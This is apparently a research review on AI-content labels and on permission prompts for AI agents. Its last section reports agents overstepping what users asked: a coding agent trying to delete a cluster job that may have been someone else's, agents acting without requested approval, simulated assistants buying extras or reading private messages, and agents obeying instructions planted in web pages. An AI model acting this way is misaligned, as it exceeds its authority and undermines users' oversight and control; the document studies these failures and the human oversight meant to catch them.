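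The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of its range, and reduced interest in the policy by about 3% of the range. As in the American experiment, the label did not significantly change support for the policy. General concern about online misinformation did not change significantly either. Gallegos and colleagues found no loss of perceived accuracy, possibly because they described their AI as an expert.

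Wang and colleagues first told half of the participants what generative AI is and that news organisations were starting to use it. This made the label less damaging, although they had expected the opposite. By a rough calculation from their figures, the label lowered the article's score by about 0.24 points among people who had not read this explanation and 0.08 among those who had. Surprise may explain part of this penalty. If so, the penalty has probably shrunk since 2024, when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

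Readers may also overestimate what the AI did. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label made people distrust headlines, even those that were true or written by humans, because they assumed that an AI had produced the whole article. Readers would therefore distrust a labeled newspaper article as if AI had written it, even if the newspaper had used AI only to tidy up the wording.

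#### What people believe about a news photo

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a real article about protests in California from the news site The Conversation. The picture was either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line stating its source. Participants then chose whether to subscribe to the site's weekly newsletter, and the study also measured their opinions.

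Neither the AI image nor the label changed the sign-up rate much. The rate was 36.5% with the uncredited photograph and between 37.0% and 39.3% in the other three groups.

Afterwards the researchers asked whether the picture was AI-generated. Of those who had seen the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said yes, compared with 45.8% of those who had seen the AI image without a label, so people were close to guessing. When the real photograph was credited to the photographer's agency, 42.9% still said it was AI-generated. The AI label helped people identify the AI image, but many still got it wrong.

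People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to subscribe to the newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the image affect behaviour more than its actual origin. That is plausible, but they randomised the pictures rather than people's beliefs about them, and asked about the picture only after people had decided whether to subscribe. Readers who already distrusted the site may have been both less likely to subscribe and quicker to suspect AI. The experiment does show that a credit line does little to reassure readers that a photograph is real.

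### Origin is not the same as truth

The experiments are more consistent than they appear, because a post's origin matters more for some judgements than for others. A reader can assess an argument for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it. Knowing who wrote a factual report gives some indication of how careful the reporting was. The origin of a picture that supposedly records an event may be decisive, since an AI-generated image of an explosion is not evidence that one happened. These differences suggest that a label should have little effect on persuasion, a modest effect on the perceived accuracy of text and a larger effect on belief in realistic images, and researchers have found roughly this pattern.

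Even for images, "AI-generated" doesn't mean "false", since a newspaper can illustrate a true story with a synthetic picture. A real photograph can also mislead if its caption is false. Researchers therefore distinguish process labels, which describe how someone made the content, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. Article 50 requires a process label, although one of its purposes is to reduce deception.

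In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared labels identifying content as AI-generated with labels warning that it is misleading, in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI image. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, though the gap between "False" and "AI-Generated" could have been chance. In the second, a label stating both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

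The difference was clearer for sharing. In both experiments, the plain AI label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, every label that didn't mention AI reduced intended sharing and liking. People may share a picture because it is funny or makes their side look good, and both reasons can still hold after they learn it is synthetic.

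Every post in these experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as an improvement. On a real platform, a harm label depends on someone checking the claim and judging it correctly, which takes time and invites accusations of bias. Software can apply a process label automatically when it finds a machine-readable mark, but it will put the same label on a fabricated riot as on a harmless picture of a made-up kitchen.

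A label could also show which parts of an image were altered and why the creator used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a magazine creator who used AI to extend pictures to fit the page and feared that a label would make people think the whole post was synthetic and scroll past. LeeYouk built a prototype that lets creators mark the alterations and explain them, and 15 creators and 15 viewers tried it. Viewers used the explanations to judge how trustworthy a post was, but they didn't always trust a picture even when they approved of the explanation.

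LeeYouk also cites research finding that detailed disclosures in news articles made readers check sources more often, as disclosures are meant to do. The disclosures also lowered trust and subscriptions, although readers had said they wanted the detail. A publisher who looked only at subscriptions would have good reason to keep the label short.

### Effects on other posts

Most of these experiments tested labels only on AI content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) also included true claims and human-made images. In the study, 1,354 people in the EU and the United States saw 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI or human-made image, and said whether they believed each claim. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels with some mistakes. The table compares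 both labeled groups with the unlabeled one.

| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More people rejected the claim |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer people believed the claim |
| Human-made | False | Fewer people rejected the claim |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

Labels on AI images had the intended effect, but it was small. People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with labelled AI images, compared with 82.1% when the images were unlabelled. Labels also made people more sceptical of true stories with AI images and more trusting of false stories with real photographs.

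With labels, people became very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, by a margin that only just reached statistical significance. The researchers had considered that labels might remind people to think about whether every post was true, or at least prompt a closer look at the labelled ones, but either effect should have improved their judgment. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used the label as a shortcut, treating "AI-generated" as a sign that a claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true.

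This shortcut makes labelling mistakes more harmful. In the third group, a third of the AI images had no label and a third of the human-made ones were wrongly labelled. Participants still relied on the labels for AI images, so they were more likely to believe a false claim if its AI image had no label. However, they did not trust the labels completely. Even in the group with perfect labelling, 67.3% said they had noticed AI images without a label. Over three-quarters of the people who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

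The researchers couldn't find enough real posts that paired a true claim with an AI image, so they created some by rewriting the captions of misleading posts to make them true. Viewers may have found it odd that a true story was illustrated with an AI image. That reaction could fade if such illustrations become common.

#### The implied authenticity effect

If some posts carry an AI label, viewers may assume the rest are genuine. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. It resembles an earlier finding that fact-checking warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe headlines without one.

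*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested for this effect in 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, half with real news photographs and half with images that AI had generated or altered, and rated whether the event shown had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

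Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images they were attached to by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Smaller text under each label stated that AI had generated the media, so the comparison shows only that the word "Misleading" had no measurable additional effect. Seeing labels also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth of the direct effect.

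Whether this is a problem depends on which images gained. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which could be chance. The experiment was too small to establish whether the two figures differ. If the increase is mostly confined to real photographs of real events, labels are making people more accurate, because people should believe those images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' result is more worrying because the posts that gained there paired real photographs with false claims.

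The effect may also be specific to images. When Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on headlines, they found no similar increase for the unlabelled ones.

### When partial labelling does more harm than good

No platform labels every AI image, so the result depends on coverage, the share of the content that ought to carry a label and does. Suppose a feed contains 100 fakes made with AI. A label lowers belief in a fake by 9 percentage points, while the presence of labels elsewhere raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 2. The numbers are invented, but their ratio is close to the one in the German experiment. With coverage *c*, the average change in belief across all the fakes is

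−9*c* + 2(1 − *c*) = 2 − 11*c*.

| Coverage | Labelled fakes | Unlabelled fakes | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 × −9 = −540 | 40 × 2 = +80 | −4.6 points |
| 30% | 30 × −9 = −270 | 70 × 2 = +140 | −1.3 points |
| 18% | 18 × −9 = −162 | 82 × 2 = +164 | About zero |
| 10% | 10 × −9 = −90 | 90 × 2 = +180 | +0.9 points |

The break-even point is *c* = 2/11, or about 18%. Below that, labelling makes people believe fakes more, on average, than they would with no labels.

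That threshold is low, but it is calculated as if all fakes were equally harmful. People who want to deceive others will try to avoid a label, while someone posting an obvious fantasy has little reason to. If believing an unlabelled fake does four times as much harm as believing a labelled one, the break-even threshold rises to 47% (4 × 2(1 − *c*) = 9*c*, so *c* = 8/17).

Misleading posts with real photographs raise the break-even number further. Suppose the feed also contains 300 of these, and the labels make each one 2 points more believable. They add 600 points to the total, and no AI label can apply to them. Even if all fakes are equally harmful, the platform must now label about 73 of the 100 AI fakes to break even. But true posts with real photographs also become more believable, a benefit the sum leaves out. In a feed where most unlabelled posts are true, that benefit could be larger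 than all the harm.

The calculation also assumes that a handful of labels creates as much false confidence as a great many. That may be wrong. Suppose instead that the increase grows in proportion to coverage and reaches 2 points when the platform labels half of the fakes, as in the German experiment. The average change is then

−9*c* + 4*c*(1 − *c*) = −5*c* − 4*c*²,

which is below zero at any coverage. On this assumption, even sparse labelling reduces belief in the AI fakes overall. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested only one level of coverage, so their data can't show which assumption is closer to the truth. An experiment that showed different groups labels on 10%, 50% and 90% of the fakes could.

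### From a survey to a real feed

All the experiments on posts asked participants to judge whether something was true or had really happened. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told people at the start that their task was to identify false claims. Someone scrolling through a feed usually has no such task, spends a few seconds on each post and may never wonder whether it is true. The experiments measure how people use a label once they are thinking about truth, so they probably overstate its effect on both the labelled post and neighbouring posts.

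Experiments also make labels easier to notice than they would be on a phone. Participants saw one post at a time, and researchers typically excluded those who failed attention checks. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at faces. Labels drew attention early, and people looked at labelled faces in more but shorter glances. A label can therefore affect how people look at a picture, but a laboratory screen showing one face has none of a phone's distractions.

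Real posts come with other information that may outweigh a label. Höltervennhoff's and Pawelczyk's teams both blurred the account names and left out likes and comments, so that participants would react only to the post. On a real feed, viewers know whether a picture comes from a friend, a newspaper or a stranger, and may trust or dismiss it because of its source.

The participants were not typical either. Those in the German experiment were 31 on average, and only four of the 877 were 65 or over. Older and less experienced internet users may be more easily fooled by AI images, so they could learn more from a label, but they might also be less likely to notice or understand it.

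A single session of one or two dozen posts also can't show what happens over months. Viewers might come to pay less attention to the label, as people do with security warnings that never change. Or they might learn that the label is usually right and rely on it more, which would also strengthen the implied authenticity effect.

People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to what they share. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the plain AI label barely changed what people said they would do, but *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites newer studies in which engagement fell for labelled content. A platform could measure the effect on sharing directly by varying the wording or position of its labels randomly across accounts and counting shares. It would still have to ask some users what they believed, preferably a day or two later so the question couldn't affect how they read the post.

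## AI labels on content: how much gets labelled

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that labels make people trust unlabelled images slightly more, so the overall effect of labels depends on how much AI-made content is labelled. Platforms publish very little about this, so outside researchers search for AI-made posts and count how many have labels, or upload their own AI-made files and check whether the platform labels them.

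### How a label reaches a post

The simplest way to label a post is for its creator to declare that AI made it. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues report that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all let creators do this. TikTok and YouTube require it for realistic AI content. Instagram requires it for realistic video and audio but not for still images. X doesn't require it, though it bans some kinds of synthetic media.

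A platform can also add the label itself. It can tell when a file came from its own AI tools, and it can check other files for a machine-readable mark. A common mark is Content Credentials, metadata that can record which camera, editing software or AI system produced a file, according to The Washington Post. An industry coalition called C2PA oversees the standard.

If a file has no mark, the platform can use a detector, which estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. YouTube introduced one in May 2026. Because detectors make mistakes, YouTube lets creators remove a label its detector added, but not a label based on a more reliable signal.

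#### How marks get lost

Metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and anyone who wants to pass off a fake as real can delete it. Platforms also remove it when they process uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts and found that most of the original marks were missing. Those that remained were marks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read, such as Google's SynthID watermark, which is part of the image. Only TikTok consistently added a new mark to the file to match its label.

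Someone who saves a labelled video from one site and posts it on another may therefore upload a file that no longer carries any marker the second site could detect. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an investigation by the non-profit AI Forensics, traced an AI-generated clip of a huge explosion to a YouTube channel that specialises in such clips. The channel had disclosed that the clip was synthetic, but other people then shared it on TikTok, without a label, as real footage from Iran.

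Even when a mark survives, a platform may not read it, because AI companies use different formats. Meta AI puts its mark in a metadata field defined by IPTC, a standards body for the news media. In a test in March 2026, Instagram recognised some of these images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

### What the Digital Services Act expects

Article 50 leaves out sites that only host content, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, covers them. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public security or fundamental rights. Under Article 35(1)(k), they should consider putting "prominent markings" on deepfakes and giving users an easy way to indicate that something is a deepfake.

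The list only gives options, so a platform that leaves a deepfake unlabelled has not necessarily broken the law. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections go further and recommend clear labels that stay on when users reshare the content. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify what a label should look like or how many mistakes a detector may make. The Act does require platforms to enforce their own terms, which on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube include the rules for creators.

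Platforms also have to record their moderation decisions in a public database, but it has no filter for labelling, so it can't show how much AI content received a label. Of the four platforms, only Instagram has entries that allow a useful breakdown. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% of Instagram's entries concerned synthetic media, and in almost all of those cases Instagram removed the content or showed it to fewer people.

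### A third of the deepfakes

To measure this directly, Rijsbosch and colleagues opened new accounts on the four platforms at the end of August 2026 and searched for 20 keywords. Fifteen were about subjects where deepfakes could harm the public, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five were about AI, such as "deepfake". The searches produced 10,722 posts.

Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They first decided whether AI or another technique had generated or substantially altered the images, and said yes only if they saw clear signs, such as missing shadows or garbled lettering. They then applied the European Commission's definition of a deepfake, judging each post as someone with little digital experience would after watching it once at normal speed.

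All three examined the first 50 posts, and two examined each of the rest. The pairs agreed 84% of the time on whether a post was a deepfake, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.68, which is fairly good for such a difficult judgement.

The researchers identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts found with the public-harm keywords. Fourteen of those 43 (33%) carried the platform's AI label, added by either the creator or the platform. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Labels were more common on posts found with the AI keywords, perhaps because creators who mention AI in a caption are also more willing to declare it.

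The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, but view counts were available for only 59 posts. The figure includes labelled deepfakes and those found with AI keywords. The researchers also collected posts that the platforms recommended, which are likely to be popular, so a typical deepfake probably reaches far fewer people.

The annotators may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts carried an AI label even though the annotators had found no clear signs of AI in them. If people who make convincing fakes are more careful to remove the marks, the share labelled among the fakes the annotators missed could be even lower than a third.

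In the earlier hypothetical feed with 100 fakes, labels broke even at 18% coverage, or at 47% if unlabelled fakes did four times as much harm. Coverage of 33% falls between the two, so on those assumptions the labels could do either net good or net harm.

#### The upload test

On 21 September, the same team used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files from an empty account and checked for labels 24 hours later. They posted only the videos to YouTube. The table also shows two results from the full set of 10,722 posts.

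| Platform | Test files labelled | Labels visible without opening the description | Labels added by creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 60% | 42% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 100% | 37% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 100% | Unknown |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 82% | Unknown |
| All four | 36 of 59 (61%) | – | – |

Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark. The other two, from a tool called Luma, had only a visible watermark. Excluding Luma's files, the platforms labelled only 34 of 52 uploads (65%), even though nobody had tampered with the marks.

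TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, which both contained it. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. Google owns only YouTube, so Instagram, TikTok and X can recognise another company's content. Instagram and YouTube each labelled one of Luma's files, so they probably use more than metadata.

The platforms did much better on these files than on the deepfakes people had posted. One likely reason is that the researchers uploaded their files untouched, while many real posts have lost their marks through copying, editing or deliberate removal. Getting better at reading marks would not help platforms with those posts.

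### What has improved since 2025

In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues examined the top search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. The publication Indicator ran an upload test on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in October 2025 and repeated it in March 2026.

| Audit | What it measured | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | AI content in search results | TikTok 42% and 59% in two rounds; Instagram 3 of 13 posts |
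| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 uploads to five platforms | 33% overall; Pinterest did best, at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, uploaded to five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | AI content in search results | 58% of all AI content; 33% of deepfakes on public-harm subjects |
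| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% |

The clearest improvement is that labelling depends less on creators. In June 2025, creators had added all but one of the labels on the AI videos that Stanusch and colleagues found on TikTok, although TikTok had told regulators that it labelled more than 4 million AI-generated videos within a year. By August 2026, creators accounted for only 37% of TikTok's labels.

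Instagram's labelling has probably improved a great deal, although a rise from 14% to 82% in six months looks implausible. The choice of AI tools doesn't explain the rise. Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in the September test Instagram labelled all five files made with those companies' tools. Five files is a tiny sample, however, and Indicator found that the result could depend on the device used for the upload. Instagram now labels more of the test files than its rivals do, but it shows 40% of its labels only in the post's description, where few people are likely to look.

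The search-based figures are less comparable. Stanusch and colleagues counted AI disclosures in captions and hashtags, while Rijsbosch and colleagues ignored captions but included visible watermarks in the 58%. The audits also used different search terms. The 33% covers only deepfakes, which are probably harder to detect than ordinary AI content because their makers have more reason to hide that AI was used.

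#### China

China goes further than the EU by making platforms partly responsible for checking for marks, so it would be a useful comparison. But none of the labelling audits that Rijsbosch and colleagues review covers Chinese platforms under the rules that took effect in September 2025.

The upload test offers indirect evidence about AI tools. Files from Kling AI, which belongs to the Chinese company Kuaishou, and the video from another tool, HappyHorse, carried both a visible watermark and an "AIGC" entry in the metadata, consistent with China's requirement for both kinds of mark. The four platforms labelled only 4 of the 11 uploads from these two tools. Marks that meet one country's rules may therefore have little effect on platforms that don't check for them.

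### Why creators stay silent

Platforms can't read a mark that has been lost, so how much AI content gets labelled also depends on whether creators are willing to declare that they used AI, and they have good reasons not to.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments on how people judge someone who discloses using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Saying that a human had reviewed the work, or that AI had only proofread it, did not prevent the loss of trust.

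Schilke and Reimann report that the penalty for disclosing AI use appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a legal duty to disclose doesn't remove it. The penalty was smaller but still present among people who like technology and think AI is accurate. If enforcement is weak, competitors who don't disclose can avoid the penalty that honest creators face.

Getting caught costs even more trust than disclosing, which should encourage honesty, but only if getting caught is likely enough. Suppose that disclosure costs a designer 20% of clients' trust, as in the experiment, and exposure costs 30%, an invented figure. If *p* is the chance of exposure, silence costs less on average as long as

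*p* × 30 < 20,

or *p* is below two-thirds. If the chance is one in three, silence costs an average of 10%, half the price of honesty. A designer may have other reasons to be honest, and a small platform label may do less damage than a public accusation. But the example shows how poor detection can also discourage voluntary disclosure.

#### Likes and shares

Labelling AI content can also reduce the attention that creators earn money from. In *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in one online experiment and 371 in another, with posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports that the AI-generated label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset,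 and by about 27 points for informative posts. With the AI-enhanced label, the drops were roughly half as large.

Those figures probably overstate the loss on a real platform. Participants compared AI posts with posts labelled as human-created, whereas ordinary human posts carry no label. Participants were also looking at profiles for a study instead of scrolling through a feed.

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2026) combined eight experiments with data from TikTok after the platform introduced its disclosure policy. Posts that disclosed AI use received 7% to 8% fewer likes in an analysis of more than 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* in the newsletter Science Says. The experiments suggest that viewers feel less connected to a creator who seems to have made less effort. Disclosures that signalled more effort reduced the loss.

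By contrast, Stanusch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. But they had only 140 different AI videos, and likes vary so much between TikTok videos that a sample this small could easily miss a 7% difference. Also, 86% of the videos came from accounts that mass-produce AI content. Viewers probably feel little personal connection to such accounts, so there is less connection for a label to weaken. The two TikTok results are therefore compatible, and the larger study is better evidence of how much engagement an ordinary creator could lose from a label.

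Platforms make money from engagement too, which gives them a reason to keep labels discreet. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers behind the Instagram experiments, told Sørensen that many platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook, and cited a Meta figure that only about 0.006% of users engaged with the labels. People can notice a label without tapping it, so that figure doesn't show how many saw one. YouTube, by contrast, announced in May 2026 that it would place its AI labels more prominently.

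Authors seem to face similar incentives. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites an analysis of 14,419 self-published novels in which books with substantial AI-written text reached high sales ranks, and none of them carried an AI disclosure. The analysis used AI-detection software, which may have misclassified some books.

### Campaign ads in the 2026 US midterms

By mid-October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, had identified 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of the videos contained no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

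The true share without a disclosure may well be higher. For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project found the ads by following news reports, watching for AI visuals and searching for AI disclaimers. Searching for disclaimers finds only ads that disclose AI use, and a convincing ad without one could go unnoticed. However, relying on news reports may overstate the share if journalists mostly cover undisclosed deepfakes.

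Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute much of the missing disclosure to a patchwork of state laws. The 70% therefore measures how often voters weren't told about the AI, including the many cases where campaigns broke no law by not disclosing it.

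## Permission prompts in AI agents

An AI agent's permission prompt pauses its work until the user answers, whereas viewers can scroll past an AI label. The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, using software tools to search an inbox, edit a file, send a message or pay for something. Many agents ask for permission before any step that could have consequences outside the conversation.

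AI agents ask for permission because they sometimes do more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs running on a computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Agents can also misjudge how much an action will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page.

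Developers, rather than laws, mostly determine when AI agents ask for permission, and their products differ a good deal. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, users had to approve every action covered by a permission setting. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, users could not set permissions, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. Claude's chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting but sometimes acted without asking when it inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner conclude that frequent prompts can make users think they have more control than they do.

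Payments are one exception, since customers may have to authenticate them. But according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, customers can put preferred retailers on a list and then pay them without further authentication, which would let an agent choose and buy from those shops by itself.

Consent rules assume that people properly consider the prompts they answer. Permission prompts are a good test of this assumption because people should be more likely to consider them than other consent prompts. Each one concerns a specific action, the user's own files or money may be at stake, and the user can still say no.

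### What users approve

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company's earlier article reported 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who judges every prompt perfectly will still approve 99.9% of them. The comparison with plans is only suggestive, since people can reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach. But it shows that the same users will push back when an agent asks about something they have a view on.

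Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

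Laboratory research on habituation would predict that decline. But some of it could have another cause, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. Some may also have assumed, correctly, that the researchers wouldn't let them do any damage. A developer whose own work was at risk would probably look harder. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells an agent that gets more done when nobody interrupts it. The true figure for real work may well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

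### When supervising is the task

A smaller experiment, also from August 2026, makes people's judgement look much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, errands and a trip to the airport. Participants read plain-language descriptions of the assistant's 18 actions, such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35". Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

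One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the excess actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they were clearly telling the two apart. Thirty of the 34 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts the call as excess because nobody had asked for it, but many travellers might welcome it, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake. Without that call, the group blocked 138 of 204 excess actions, or 68%.

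Results from two other tests fall between Anthropic's result and this one, or slightly above it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock.

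| Study | Requests per person | Share that deserved refusal | What participants were doing | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 in some sessions | One request per session | Taking part in a coding study | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 12 | 50% | Reviewing an agent's requests | 45% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 18 | 39% | Supervising an assistant | 59.6% |
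| Wauters | About 10 per game | About 34% | Looking for threats in a game | About 67% |

#### What could explain the gap

The number of prompts explains little of the gap between Anthropic's testers and Yan's group. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands, still about 43 points below Yan's group.

Wording probably matters more. Anthropic's testers saw computer commands, while Yan's participants read everyday sentences that stated the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Hossain and colleagues varied the wording directly. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the filename sounds harmless, but the file contains the individual invoices. A prompt that describes only the next step gives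 the user no way to know that.

In one study, participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description, 43.3% when they also saw the exact details, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instruction and a full history of what the agent had done. Approvals fell to 24.2% with a fourth version of the prompt, which contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence just above the buttons.

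The last improvement could be chance. Approvals fell by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Most of the gain came from telling people things that an ordinary prompt leaves out. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 seconds with the fourth version, and people became slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

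Technical wording can't fully explain the gap, because the players in Wauters's game also saw computer commands and still caught about two-thirds of the threats, although 7% of players approved every prompt. The players were there to look for threats, and about one command in three was a threat. Someone who is trying to finish a coding task and has seen only harmless requests has much less reason to look. The main cause of the gap therefore seems most likely to be the combination of whether supervising was the task and how rare bad requests were, but none of these studies varied that combination while keeping everything else the same.

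In everyday use, people are usually concentrating on something else and dangerous requests are rare. Despite its artificial setting, Anthropic's test is closer to these conditions than the other three tests. Those three are better evidence of what people can judge when they are attentive than of how often they are attentive.

### Why practitioners stop reading

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, respondents were probably less careful than they said.

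Familiarity was the main reason. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions at first, but "I stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. Another said that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of a tool meant to save time. Deadlines had the same effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it.

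Some of this inattention is sensible. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in an isolated environment where it could do little harm, and 76.6% of the survey respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. People seem to save their attention for the requests they consider risky. That works as long as they can recognise a risky request at a glance, which they could not do with the auditor's file.

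Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. Some researchers want agents to learn from past answers which actions a user is happy with. An agent that learned from a tired user's approvals would ask less often about the actions whose prompts the user had stopped reading.

### Rules written in advance

If people judge badly when an agent interrupts them, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan tested this with a second group of 35 people. Before the day began, they set one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. They could allow each kind, have the assistant ask, or never permit it.

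The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who had them blocked only 97 of 245 excess actions (39.6%). After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who answered every request (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Those rules sent 199 of the excess actions back to them as prompts, and they approved 133. Only 15 excess actions ran automatically because someone had chosen "allow". For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would not have interfered with any of the day's tasks. They couldn't have known that in advance, so "ask" was a reasonable choice, and the problem was that they later approved the requests.

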